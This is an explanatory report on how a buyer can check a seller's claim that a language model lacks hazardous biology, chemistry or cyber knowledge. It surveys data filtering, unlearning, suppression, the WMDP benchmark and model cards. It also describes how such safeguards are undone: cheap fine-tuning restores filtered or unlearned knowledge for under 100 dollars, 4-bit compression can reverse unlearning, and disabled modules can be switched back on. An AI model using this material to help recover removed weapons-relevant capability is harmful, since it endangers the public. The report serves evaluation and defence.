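# Verifying that hazardous knowledge is absent from an AI model bought from an undisclosed training process

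## What the buyer needs to know and what it can see

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training on an enormous body of text. If that text includes virology papers or code for breaking into computers, the weights can store some of their content, and a user may be able to extract it. Hazardous knowledge is information in a model that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Some developers try to keep such knowledge out of their models, or to remove it afterwards, and then tell customers that it is absent. A customer who did not train the model has to decide how far to trust that claim.

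The upstream developer trains the model and knows, or could know, what went into it. The buyer, or downstream deployer, buys, licenses or downloads the finished model and uses it. Sometimes an outside auditor is also involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the auditor's job as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments today fall well short of that because the assessors work from public documents and products.

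Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which the developer trains the model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. During this stage the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Fine-tuning comes later and takes far less data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or specialise in a trade. The buyer normally gets the last checkpoint or access to a server that runs it. The checkpoint is a long list of numbers and contains no record of the texts that shaped them.

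A hypothetical biotech software firm with forty employees sells a program that helps laboratories plan experiments, and it wants to add an assistant that answers questions about protocols. It licenses a model that the seller describes as "free of dangerous virology". The firm has never seen the training data and has far too little computing power to train a comparable model.

### Three claims behind one phrase

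"Free of dangerous virology" could mean that the model never learned the knowledge, because the developer used data filtering to keep hazardous material out of the training data. It could mean that the developer removed the knowledge after the model had learned it, which is what unlearning ought to mean. Or the knowledge may still be in the weights but be kept out of the model's outputs, which is suppression. The firm should care which of these it is buying, because somebody could recover knowledge that is still in the weights.

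The research vocabulary is not much help here. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that the field uses "unlearning" for too many different things, and they would keep the word for one strict meaning. Call the whole training set D and the part to forget F. Unlearning then succeeds if the altered model is close enough to the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch on D without F:

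Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the altered model, Θ_R is the retrained one and τ is the tolerance. L is the spread of models that a procedure can produce, since randomness in training means the same data won't give exactly the same weights twice.

Many methods called unlearning are not designed to remove knowledge from a model. Yoon and colleagues list methods that lower the probability of particular outputs, scramble the model's internal activity on a topic, replace facts with other facts, train the model to refuse, or add a filter around the model while leaving its weights unchanged. A seller could call any of these unlearning without quite lying.

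Hazardous knowledge also fits the strict definition badly, because somebody has to choose where it begins. A ban on bomb-making knowledge could cover only step-by-step instructions, or also the general chemistry behind them. "Dangerous virology" is just as unclear, and the firm and its seller may interpret such terms differently without noticing.

Suppression is more practical than true removal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that removal often means changing every parameter in the model. That is hard to do at scale and can make the model less useful, and complete erasure is still hard to guarantee. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ranks the possible outcomes from weakest, where the model stops producing the material under ordinary questioning, to strongest, where it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the material. The survey places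 most gradient-based methods, which adjust the weights in small steps, at the weakest level.

### Why the answers look alike

Suppose the firm asks its model a hard virology question and gets a wrong answer. The model may never have learned the fact, may have lost it, or may have been fine-tuned to avoid giving it.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested how far this goes by building models whose contents he knew in advance. He invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve. One model learned the cities of 108 of these people. A second was trained the same way, but without 48 of those 108 people. To make the suppressed models, he took the first model, froze its lower layers to preserve whatever they encoded, and trained only the upper layers to stop giving those 48 people's cities.

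He then asked all the models about the 48 people and measured how well the answers separated the suppressed models from the never-taught one. His measure, AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The suppressed models scored 0.52 to 0.55 on the original wording and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrased questions. From the answers alone, an examiner could barely tell a model that still contained the facts from one that had never seen them. The models were very small (124 million and 596 million weights) and the facts were single words, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial system, but the difficulty of telling the two kinds of model apart probably will.

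A model never taught about a person should not tend to rank that person's true city below the other eleven, but every model that had gone through unlearning or suppression ranked it far down. On the smaller model, the average log-probability of the right answer was about −9 for the never-taught version and −28 and −46 for the two suppressed ones. Because unlearning and suppression both had this effect, it does not show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. The test also requires a matching never-taught model for comparison, which a buyer doesn't have.

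Working without such a reference is hard even for specialists. *Eraserhead at SVELA* describes Berta and Cerquitelli's entry in a 2026 competition where teams had to label facts about fictional people as retained, forgotten or never used. They used the model's raw output scores, which is more than most paid interfaces return. Their best macro-F1 (an average over the three labels, where 1 is perfect) was 0.33, against 0.29 for the organisers' baseline. Blind guessing among three equally common labels would also get about 0.33.

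Refusals are also hard to interpret, because they may come from the weights, from hidden instructions the seller places before every conversation, or from a separate filter on the server. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can read the hidden instructions have a better chance of telling a safety constraint from a real lack of ability. Customers of a paid interface usually can't read those instructions.

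### What each kind of access allows

The buyer's access determines what it can check. The table lists levels of access from least to most and gives the usual situation for three kinds of buyer.

| Access | What the holder can do | Paid interface | Downloaded weights | Negotiated licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Send inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Examine internal activity; fine-tune | No | Yes | Sometimes |
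| Weights from before and after a change | Compare the model with its earlier version | No | Only if the developer published both | Only if the contract provides for it |
| Training data | Search for hazardous texts | No | Rarely | Usually a summary at most |
| Full training transcript | Follow, and in principle repeat, the whole training run | No | Almost never | Almost never |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls answers-only access black-box, full access to the weights white-box, and the levels in between grey-box. A paid interface that also returns output probabilities, for example, gives grey-box access. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes.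 That paper treats access as a scale, where more access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The most capable ones at present are mostly Chinese, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. A buyer who downloads one for free can run tests that a paying customer of a closed model cannot, but has no contract and often no one to ask. The buyer also cannot assume that the developer followed some common practice, because *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in safety practices between developers and no commonly adopted standards.

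If the seller removed dangerous virology knowledge from the model, the version from before the removal is, by the seller's own account, dangerous. A careful seller therefore has good reason not to give the buyer both the before and after versions.

A negotiated licence can in theory include anything. For training data, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the shallowest, the developer lists the topics and websites it excluded. At the next, it gives the share of the data that has both peaceful and harmful uses, with an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. At the deepest, it discloses the filtering process and lets the evaluator run controlled searches of the dataset. For the biotech firm, the estimate of what got past the filters would be much more useful than the list of excluded topics, which only shows what the developer meant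 to exclude.

It is doubtful that a small firm could get any of this. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who allow outside assessments typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they keep substantial influence over the timing and scope. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A forty-person software company should not expect more time than those specialists had.

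### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One correct and detailed answer about a dangerous procedure proves that the knowledge is in the model. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent, and even after a thousand wrong answers, an untested question might still elicit it. Casper and colleagues explain that black-box tests can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee that there isn't one. There are too many possible inputs to test, so testers have to guess which questions matter, and they sometimes guess wrong. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which just changing the wording or language brought back supposedly forgotten content.

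Casper and colleagues argue that looking inside the model should help, since a full understanding of its computations would be evidence against a hidden ability. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to analyze large models that thoroughly.

Even if the seller's claim is true in its strongest form and the model lacks the hazardous knowledge entirely, the model may still be able to work it out. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *UnUnlearning* with a toy example in which a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose tigers are forbidden knowledge and the developer deletes the concept perfectly. The model still has every component of "tiger", because "cat" and "zebra" depend on them. If a user describes a big striped cat in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again.

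This argument rests on an example and has no experiment behind it, but its logic is hard to fault, and it applies equally to a model that never saw a tiger in training. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to chemistry and cybersecurity, where a model may rebuild a deleted ability from harmless facts it kept. Deleting those facts too would damage the model's legitimate uses. The biotech firm, for example, needs an assistant that knows ordinary cell biology.

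A model can also get missing information from its prompt, and many products supply documents this way. If the firm connects its assistant to a library of scientific papers, the assistant can use whatever is in them, even if that information was absent from the weights the firm bought. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) states that removing information from a model's parameters guarantees nothing about its outputs in general. So even strong evidence about what a model knows doesn't establish what somebody could do with it.

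### WMDP, a set of safe stand-in questions

Testing for hazardous knowledge directly would require a list of hazardous questions and answers, and publishing that list would help the people it was meant to stop. The usual alternative is a proxy benchmark, a set of safe questions about knowledge that tends to accompany the hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the one mentioned most often in this field, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised the project with the company Scale AI, and it cost more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants in the three subject areas wrote the questions.

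The current version of the paper gives a total of 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The launch announcement, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives an earlier total of 4,157. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The standard scoring takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out, scored 82.2 percent on the biology questions.

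Li and colleagues chose their questions by first outlining how an attack might proceed in each area, for instance from gathering information about a computer network to keeping control of it after a break-in. They then looked for knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous material. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model that knows nothing about that research probably lacks much of the knowledge needed to design new pathogens. In chemistry they asked about topics near the edge of the sensitive material. In cybersecurity they asked about separate parts of an attack tool, favouring parts with mainly offensive uses. They expect a low-scoring model to lack the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to put the steps together.

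At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Subject experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check the whole set against US export controls.

The team kept the 122 biology questions it had removed for containing sensitive information as a private set, and used them to test the stand-ins. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team applied its own unlearning method. This is decent evidence that scores on the harmless questions track scores on the harmful ones, though it covers only one model and one unlearning method, and only biology.

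## How knowledge is kept out or removed, and how easily it returns

Even if the biotech firm's seller is right that the model has no dangerous virology in its weights, that is only established for the model as delivered. The firm will then fine-tune it on its own protocols, probably compress it to run on cheaper machines, and connect it to a library of papers. Anyone who steals or downloads a copy can also change it for harmful purposes.

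Anyone who has a model's weights and a suitable collection of texts can teach it virology it never saw in training, much as the developer could have done. Even a true claim of absence therefore offers only as much protection, roughly, as the work needed to add the knowledge. Researchers estimate that work by fine-tuning the model until the knowledge returns and measuring how much training it took. Restoring knowledge that is really gone should take about as much training as teaching it for the first time, while restoring knowledge the developer only suppressed takes much less. The claim also covers only this one model, and someone who can download an equally able unfiltered model has no reason to attack it.

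### Data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed public test of data filtering in language models. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted models that lacked the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's biology questions.

Their filter starts with a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents, which WMDP's makers had collected as examples of what a model should forget. A program then searched every training document and flagged those with two or more of the terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed this stage, which takes little compute because it only involves looking up words.

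Keywords also catch many harmless biology documents, so the second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology papers that it had to learn to let through. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold from the training set. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the models.

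Only the "weak" filter used the classifier, and only in the second of two training phases. The first phase used 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of general web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter dropped every document the keywords flagged, which removed 8.42 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but removed only 4.96 percent in the second, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. A keyword list alone discards a lot of legitimate biology that the biotech firm might want.

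The team trained several models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on the same amount of text. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

Some of those questions can be guessed from the answer options, so the team also used two stricter versions. The first kept only the 868 multiple-choice questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The filtered models did clearly worse on these than the unfiltered model, though not quite as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. For the second, the team presented 1,076 questions without listing the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models scored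 at chance on these. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small update to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it for far longer than any model with safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps, so the improvement is more than tenfold.

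The filter did not stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the model understands the paper much better than the reader does.

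The team also added deliberately false biology to the second training phase, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

These models are small by current standards, and the team did not train them to follow instructions, as developers do with commercial assistants. The results also concern only factual knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic language were much less successful, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude can come from documents of any kind.

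### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than 100 dollars. One full fine-tuning run took roughly 10 hours on a single high-end chip, which rents for about 5 dollars an hour. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the length of attack their models withstood.

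The "under 100 dollars" estimate covers only the cheapest part of an attack on a language model, because it assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that good data is the main obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Their own attack used a ready-made research dataset from the WMDP project. They guess that assembling something comparable could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that a truly dangerous dataset would be harder still to assemble. Nobody has measured the actual cost or difficulty.

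For biological models, the data is often available for free. Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes members of the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models. These work on the same principle as text models, but learn by filling in hidden positions in sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use them to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with data filters ranging from narrow (removing only proteins of viruses that infect humans) to wide (removing all viral proteins and their close relatives).

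Filtering worked, and worked better in bigger models. One test compares the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were left out of training. The filter therefore removed about two thirds of the benefit of scale on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

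However, the filter's effect varied considerably between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for most of the drop in performance on both viral prediction and mutation ranking, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference to the mutation test. A seller could therefore truthfully report a large average effect from a filter that had little effect on the viruses a buyer cares about.

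Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored nearly all of the missing capability. The 3-billion-weight model was the most expensive to restore, taking 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or 47 to 79 dollars. The same figures imply about 15 dollars for the 650-million-weight model, and the smallest models recovered before the team's first measurement. The cost rises with model size, and the team thinks it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But because most relevant protein data is public, the total cost in the most expensive case here is close to 80 dollars. The team trained only one model per configuration, so the differences between sizes are less certain than the finding that fine-tuning restores the capability.

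Two earlier studies tested a commercially relevant case, the open-weight DNA model Evo 2. Its developers deliberately left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced the BioRiskEval tests and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version. After less than one chip-hour of fine-tuning, the model predicted sequences from some excluded viruses as well as it predicted harmless DNA. The improvement carried over poorly to more distantly related viruses. After 29 chip-hours, the model's correlation with laboratory data on mutations had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, about the level of an existing protein model trained without such a filter.

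Wei and colleagues also got a correlation of 0.159 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical formula to Evo 2's internal activity. They take this as a sign that the knowledge was there despite the filter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they fitted the formula using several thousand labelled measurements. The same technique reached roughly 0.10 on an ordinary text model that had no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's internals clearly added something, but much of the score may have come from the labels. All these correlations are low, and the team says they don't amount to a real-world threat.

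*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. The team fine-tuned the same Evo 2 model on genomes of harmful human viruses, and made a control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. On genomes that neither version had seen, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The team also tested predictions of which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, having kept that virus out of all the training. The version fine-tuned on human viruses had an AUROC of 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, while a specialised tool reached 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore partly reversed the filter, but the resulting model performed worse than an existing tool. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

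Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, because none exists. The protein study's main contribution was this kind of comparison. Its team trained both filtered and unfiltered versions of a model, so they could say what full recovery would look like.

### Finer filters and larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether it helps to filter training data by token instead of by document. If a news story about farming contains one sentence about a disease, a token filter can remove just that sentence, while a document filter must keep or drop the whole story. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep it out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving the rest of biology.

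The measure of success is a slowdown in learning. If a filtered model trained with compute C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount C′, the slowdown is C/C′. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the best form of token filtering. Both figures grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

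The knowledge is easier to put back than a 7,000-fold slowdown might suggest. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the same models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one, and compared the amount of text needed with that for a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as RMU. Token filtering took 3 times as much if the medical words stayed in the training text but the model was not trained to predict them, and 13 times as much if a blank marker replaced them.

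The figure of 1.5 is far below the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The two experiments differ in topic, model size, unlearning method and definition of recovery, so it's hard to say which difference explains the gap. One plausible reason is that medicine is so common in ordinary text that a document filter leaves more of it behind than it would of specialised virology. A buyer shouldn't assume that filtering gives a fixed amount of protection. The protection depends on whether the seller filtered documents or smaller pieces, and on how much slipped through.

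The choice also affects how well a developer can control the model afterwards. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with blank markers learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model.

### Unlearning, and why it often hides knowledge

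Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who already has a finished model would have to retrain it. Unlearning modifies the existing model and takes much less compute. RMU and NPO are two of the best-known unlearning methods.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, comes from the WMDP project. It changes what happens inside the model when it reads text on the unwanted topic. Write h(x) for the altered model's internal activity at some layer on reading text x, and h₀(x) for the original model's. RMU adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

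‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here u is a random direction, c sets its strength and α balances the two terms. The first term pushes the model's activity on hazardous text towards noise, and the second keeps its activity on ordinary text where it was. Training can satisfy both terms without erasing the stored facts, by blocking only the model's usual way of retrieving them.

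Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on a model's outputs. It trains the model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than a frozen copy of the original model does. The frozen copy stops the model from collapsing into gibberish, but it also limits how far the weights move.

By 2025, plenty of evidence showed that unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. Deeb and Roger (2024) used brief fine-tuning to restore most of the unlearned models they tested, and Łucki and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few examples could bring back supposedly removed abilities. Both results have held up well, and three of the 2026 papers discussed here build on them. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern in their own RMU model, whose performance on medical text began to recover almost as soon as fine-tuning started.

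Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. They examined the directions in which a model's internal activity varies most when it reads hazardous biology. The strongest directions represented general things that harmless text also uses, such as broad biological terms and common English words. Specific dangerous facts were in the weaker directions. Older unlearning methods put 33 to 41 percent of their measured changes into the 50 strongest directions, and fine-tuning to recover the knowledge put 34 percent there. Because both changed the same parts of the model, fine-tuning could easily undo the unlearning. Damaging these general directions also makes the model worse at everything else.

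Their method, RepSelect, damps the strongest directions before each change, so the change mostly affects the weaker ones. They compared it with five older methods, allowing every method the same small loss of performance on ordinary text. The table gives the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, assigned to each token of the right answer to held-out WMDP biology questions.

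| Version of the model | As delivered | After fine-tuning to recover the knowledge | After fine-tuning on harmless biology text | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% | 16.6% | 14.7% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% | 14.2% | 14.0% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

NPO reached the damage limit before it had removed much knowledge. Some of RepSelect's lead therefore reflects how much knowledge it removed, as well as how well the removal lasted. With looser limits, the older methods still never got below 11 percent after recovery, so the lead isn't just due to the limit that Sondej and colleagues chose.

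The result is promising, but it rests on only 95 biology questions, and the attempt to recover the knowledge used a few hundred short texts, compared with 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. When the models wrote out answers after that attempt, RepSelect's answers contained 16.9 percent of the reference answers' words, compared with 28.3 percent for the original model's. Some of that overlap must come from ordinary words, so it's unclear how much knowledge it represents. The table doesn't show that unlearning has caught up with filtering.

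### Compression can undo unlearning

Companies often compress a model before they run it. A common form, 4-bit quantisation, replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 allowed values, which cuts the memory the model needs to about a quarter. Companies do this only to save money, but compression can bring back knowledge that appeared to be missing when the seller tested the model.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain how compressing a model can undo unlearning. Unlearning typically makes tiny changes to a huge number of weights across the whole model. By the paper's estimate, the change to a single weight in an 8-billion-weight model may be around 0.000002, while the values allowed after compression are at least 0.0008 apart. Compression therefore usually rounds a weight to the same value it would have had without the unlearning. If this happens to enough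 weights, the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original.

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compression brought back up to 83 percent of the forgotten knowledge. Newer measurements show much smaller rebounds. On WMDP biology, Sadhu and colleagues used a simple unlearning method to lower a Llama model's score from 76.3 percent correct to 26.0 percent, and compression raised it to 31.0. Their largest rebound was on cybersecurity questions with a Qwen model, from 27.0 to 40.3 percent. Several other combinations of method and model showed no rebound, and sometimes the score fell slightly further. Their general conclusion, that forgotten knowledge returns under compression, is therefore stronger than their numbers support. In the RepSelect table, compression changes the scores of the two unlearned models by at most 0.3 percentage points, which also suggests that the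 effect is far from universal.

Some of the unlearning methods whose effects survived compression had badly damaged the model. One left Llama at 23 percent on the biology questions before and after compression, but also cut its score on a broad test of general knowledge from 60 percent to 20, which is worse than guessing. A buyer who saw only the biology score would think the unlearning had worked well.

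Sadhu and colleagues propose a remedy that finds the parts of the model most responsible for the unwanted answers and makes each change there large enough to survive rounding. It kept general ability nearly intact. The removal also survived compression, which lowered the biology score from 43 to 39 percent, still well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. They did not test the remedy against fine-tuning.

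### Training that confines knowledge to removable parts

A developer may want two versions of a model, one with virology for vetted laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Filtering the training data would mean training twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a method called GRAM that produces both versions in one training run.

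GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology module is switched on and always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only part of the time. The core always learns from ordinary text. Most virology-specific knowledge should then end up in the virology module, which the developer can delete before release.

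The team tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's full training needed to predict the subject's texts equally well. A score of 1 means no loss of knowledge, and 0 would mean total ignorance. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM models with modules deleted scored about the same on the missing subjects as models trained on filtered data. In a test with five versions of the model, GRAM needed a fifth of the computing that training a separate filtered model for each version would have needed.

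GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half the training data labelled, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the subjects it was meant to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60. A filter leaves unlabelled virology papers in the training set, so the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, once a module has begun to specialise in virology, most of what the model learns from the unlabelled papers seems to end up in that module too. Roland and colleagues have not directly confirmed that explanation. GRAM's score was still well above zero, partly because any model that has learned English can predict a fair amount of a virology paper.

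The models also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones, but the test used only roughly half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody yet knows how later training to follow instructions, which every commercial assistant needs, affects the separation.

With GRAM, a buyer who has the weights also needs to know whether the seller deleted a subject's module or only switched it off. Turning a module back on restores the model's knowledge of the subject to its full level without any fine-tuning. The claim of removal may be fair if the seller deleted the module from the file, but if the seller shipped it switched off, the knowledge is only suppressed, and anyone with the file and some technical skill could restore it.

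### What survives the buyer's own changes

The biotech firm doesn't want to recover dangerous virology knowledge, but its ordinary work on the model could bring some back. The table compares how the usual changes to a model affect the main methods of keeping such knowledge out or removing it. The entries for deleted modules are partly inference because the method is so new.

| Change by the buyer | Data filtering | Unlearning | Deleted module |
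|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Held in *Deep Ignorance* | Depends on the method; circuit breaking failed quickly | Untested |
| Fine-tuning on neighbouring science | Partial return in protein models | Little change for NPO and RepSelect in one test | Untested |
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Returns, at a cost that depends mostly on data | Usually returns sooner | Held in a very light test |
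| 4-bit compression | Should hold, with nothing hidden to restore | Sometimes returns in part | Should hold, for the same reason |
| Adding documents to the prompt | Fails | Circuit breaking helped; most methods untested | Probably fails |

Filtering held up best against fine-tuning on text unrelated to biothreats. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general text of this kind, as a company adapting a model might, the filtered models' scores did not change. The same fine-tuning quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, so a firm that buys a model with that kind of safeguard could remove it by accident in an afternoon.

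The biotech firm's own data, however, is about biology. Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test by fine-tuning their largest filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. The model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead. This result may not carry over to chat assistants, because general skill at predicting mutations may transfer between proteins more easily than facts transfer between topics. Even so, the firm can't assume that the seller's claim will still hold after fine-tuning on harmless biology.

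Compression is easier to deal with, because the firm can compress the model and repeat the seller's tests on the compressed copy. If the seller filtered the training data, a large rise in the score after compression would be odd and worth asking about.

Adding the library of papers is the change that matters most for the firm's product, because a laboratory assistant would be useless if it couldn't use the papers it retrieves. The firm has to decide which papers to include and who may search them, and the seller's claim about the weights doesn't help with either decision.

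## Model cards and training-data disclosures

When the biotech firm asks its seller to support the claim "free of dangerous virology", it will probably get a document such as a model card. Many large developers publish one with each release, describing the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A model card is the easiest evidence for a buyer to get, but the seller writes it and decides what to leave out.

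Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, largely so that users could see whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. Their template includes intended uses, test results, ethical concerns and training data. They asked only for basic facts about the make-up of the training data if a developer could not describe it in full. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed a companion document for datasets, the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. In it, a dataset's creators answer a long list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it.

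A completed datasheet would help the firm more than a model card, because it has a section on data cleaning where the developer would describe a filter for hazardous virology. But both templates date from before developers worried much about weapons knowledge in language models, and neither covers a filter's error rate.

### One sentence about gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models released in August 2025. It describes in one sentence how OpenAI filtered their pretraining data. OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o.

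OpenAI's model card describes filtering for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It doesn't claim that the knowledge is absent, and the test results in the same card rule that out. Versions of the models that OpenAI had trained not to refuse seemed able to put together risk-related information for all five stages of its biological threat test. A firm that saw only the words "filtered for hazardous biosecurity knowledge" in a sales brochure would be misled about what the models can do.

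The sentence also leaves out nearly everything a buyer would need to judge the filter. OpenAI doesn't explain what the filter looks for, how much text it removed or how much hazardous text it let through. The amount let through matters a great deal because the models trained on trillions of tokens, and one part in 100,000 of a single trillion is ten million tokens. OpenAI describes the data for the later training stages only as a wide range of problems from coding, math, science and more, and doesn't say whether the same filter applied.

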